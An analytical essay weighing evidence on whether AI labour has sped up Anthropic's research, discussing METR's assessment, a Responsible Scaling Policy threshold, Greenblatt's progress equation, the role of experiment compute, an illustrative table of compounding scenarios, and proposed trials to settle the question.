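Most of these six figures use the same index or the same internal data, and the estimate rose from 1.7 to 1.9 because METR included newer models, so they don't count as six separate confirmations. Together they make it likely that progress at Anthropic has sped up, at least on tasks with clear answers, but it is much less certain that the pace has doubled.

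The exact figure matters because Anthropic has attached commitments to it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met when overall progress is, or is expected to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation by AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that by that point Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

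Anthropic told investors in its IPO prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has. In a separate report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

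The prospectus also shows how much the company is relying on the loop. In thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*|

A blogger who read Anthropic's prospectus closely concludes that "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, is the company's core business plan. Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Companies write prospectuses to sell shares, so this is better evidence of what Anthropic intends than of how fast its research is going.

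### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Progress can accelerate for reasons other than AI labour. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the present acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but 80,000 Hours reports that none of these explains why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

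Anthropic's staff think AI helps them far more than these figures suggest. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Respondents answered with little thought, and a productivity gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company.

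An equation from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt helps to show how far apart the two can be:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 · C^0.45

Research progress depends on labour, whether human or AI, and on the computing power available for testing ideas. If AI made everyone's labour 12 times as productive and computing power stayed the same, progress would be about 3.9 times faster. To double the speed of progress, labour would need to be about 3.5 times as productive. So either the staff exaggerate their gains, or the gains are mostly in work that was not limiting the company's progress.

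OpenAI asked its researchers a more careful question about what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40 per cent of the team's staff or 30 per cent of its computing power. By Greenblatt's equation, a team that could lose 40 per cent of its staff and do equally well is getting about 32 per cent more progress from its agents. The answer about computing power implies about 17 per cent more. These are hypothetical trades at a different company, and people may offer less than a tool is worth to them. But the answers suggest a much smaller effect than the polls at Anthropic do.

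The same equation raises a problem for METR's figure of 80 per cent. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, which is separate from computing power for experiments. If AI doubles the value of research labour and the company doubles its computing power for research to match, progress doubles, but the extra labour alone would have made progress only 1.46 times as fast.

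On a logarithmic scale, labour then accounts for 55 per cent of the gain. Multiplying that share by METR's 80 per cent gives about 44 per cent for AI, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. He says the result does not depend on this particular equation.

A defender of METR could reply that AI was still the underlying cause if Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive. That is a reasonable account of what happened, but it does not show what AI labour could do with a fixed stock of chips, which is what the returns parameter describes. Tadepalli's point also supports the view that research needs more than thought, since much of the gain would disappear if the company could not run more experiments. He concludes that limiting computing power for research would be an effective way to regulate AI.

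Outsiders can do little to settle the disagreement, because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

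The explanation is plausible, but readers have to trust an evaluator whose access depends on the company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic under these conditions. METR did publicly contradict Anthropic's August report, which counts in its favour. METR also acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

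### Whether the speed-up is growing

If AI has doubled the pace of research, what happens next depends on whether faster research leads to further speedups. Suppose every two years' worth of progress, measured at the old pace, doubles the speed of research again. The next doubling then takes one year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, as with Yudkowsky's designers who run on their own chips, so the whole series ends within two years. If the gain was a single step, each year continues to bring two years' worth of progress.

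Cotra makes an extrapolation of the first kind, which she calls naive, and finds that it leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mother Jones describes fears of catastrophe within months as outliers even among people who worry about such risks, most of whom expect the greatest dangers a few years from now.

The scores so far fit both possibilities almost equally well. The table below uses invented numbers for an index that was rising by 10 points a year until October 2025. In one case the pace immediately doubles to 20 points a year and stays there, while in the other it rises continuously, multiplying by about 3.5 each year.

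| Months since October 2025 | Points gained if the pace doubled once | Points gained if the pace keeps rising |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 7 |
| 12 | 20 | 20 |
| 18 | 30 | 44 |
| 24 | 40 | 90 |

The difference between the totals at six months is small enough for one unusually good model to hide it, and after a year the totals are equal. By eighteen months the gap is obvious. Scores from the first half of 2027 should therefore provide much better evidence about compounding than all the scores from 2026, provided that the tests remain hard enough to separate the best models.

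Whether progress appears to be accelerating can also depend on the method of analysis. Epoch AI tests for acceleration by fitting eight curves to the same data, the slowest of which is a constant rate of progress. It repeats this with four ways of selecting and filling in the data. One draws straight lines between record-setting models, because otherwise a company can appear to progress faster just by releasing models more often.

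Earlier in the year, Todd thought it was too early to tell in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, because Mythos was a single data point and an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain might have explained it. METR's later findings remove part of this doubt, since there are now several strong models and METR has ruled out training compute as the cause, but they do not show that the pace is still rising.

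Some evidence does point that way. METR found signs that certain growth rates had increased further in recent months, and it expects AI to contribute more without human help soon. OpenAI's success rates roughly doubled or better between March and October. Todd has extrapolated from Anthropic's automation figures and, as thezvi quotes him, expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps to do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But AI doing a growing share of the work does not mean that research is getting faster. Todd's projection also assumes that the remaining tasks will be no harder to automate than those already automated, and OpenAI's figures for different kinds of work give reason to doubt that.

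METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress in the next twelve months. This would strongly support compounding if METR were confident of it, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. The finding also covers one year at a company that, according to thezvi, has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, so continued progress could come from more chips rather than from a loop that already sustains itself.

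Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining. Greenblatt's equation suggests what that would require. With C fixed, the 0.55 takes the role of λ in Ord's equation, so the loop speeds up only if β is below 0.55. Greenblatt's equation also assumes that labour and computing power can replace each other to a moderate degree, which places it exactly on the boundary between Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting answers. If experiments are harder to replace than the equation assumes, the gain from extra labour will shrink as more is added.

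Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's team had thought a substantial acceleration unlikely, because ideas get harder to find and past progress depended heavily on growing computing power. Its estimate should therefore raise anyone's opinion of what AI labour can do. But the estimate may be too high. The tests favour tasks with answers that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration.

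### What would decide the matter

An experiment could separate the effect of AI from the effect of computing power. A company could randomly assign similar research projects to teams with and without its best agents, give every team the same budget for experiments, and have judges assess the results without knowing which teams used AI. The difference in progress would measure what AI labour adds when computing power is fixed. Repeating the experiment with each new generation of models would show whether the gain was growing. No company has published such a trial, and running one would mean taking the agents away from some researchers. Researchers have told OpenAI that they would rather lose a large part of their team than lose the agents.

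An easier step would be for companies to publish how much computing power they use for experiments each quarter, alongside the test scores. This would show how much of the acceleration Tadepalli's argument explains. The tests would also have to include open-ended research of the kind Kirgis and colleagues studied, because a company could double its pace on well-specified tasks and still take as long as before to find a good new idea.

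OpenAI wants the law to require laboratories to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement. For now, the companies decide what to measure and which outsiders get access. Anthropic has promised its own analysis of how fast its research is moving. It has also offered six METR staff access similar to that of employees, but it can withdraw that access.
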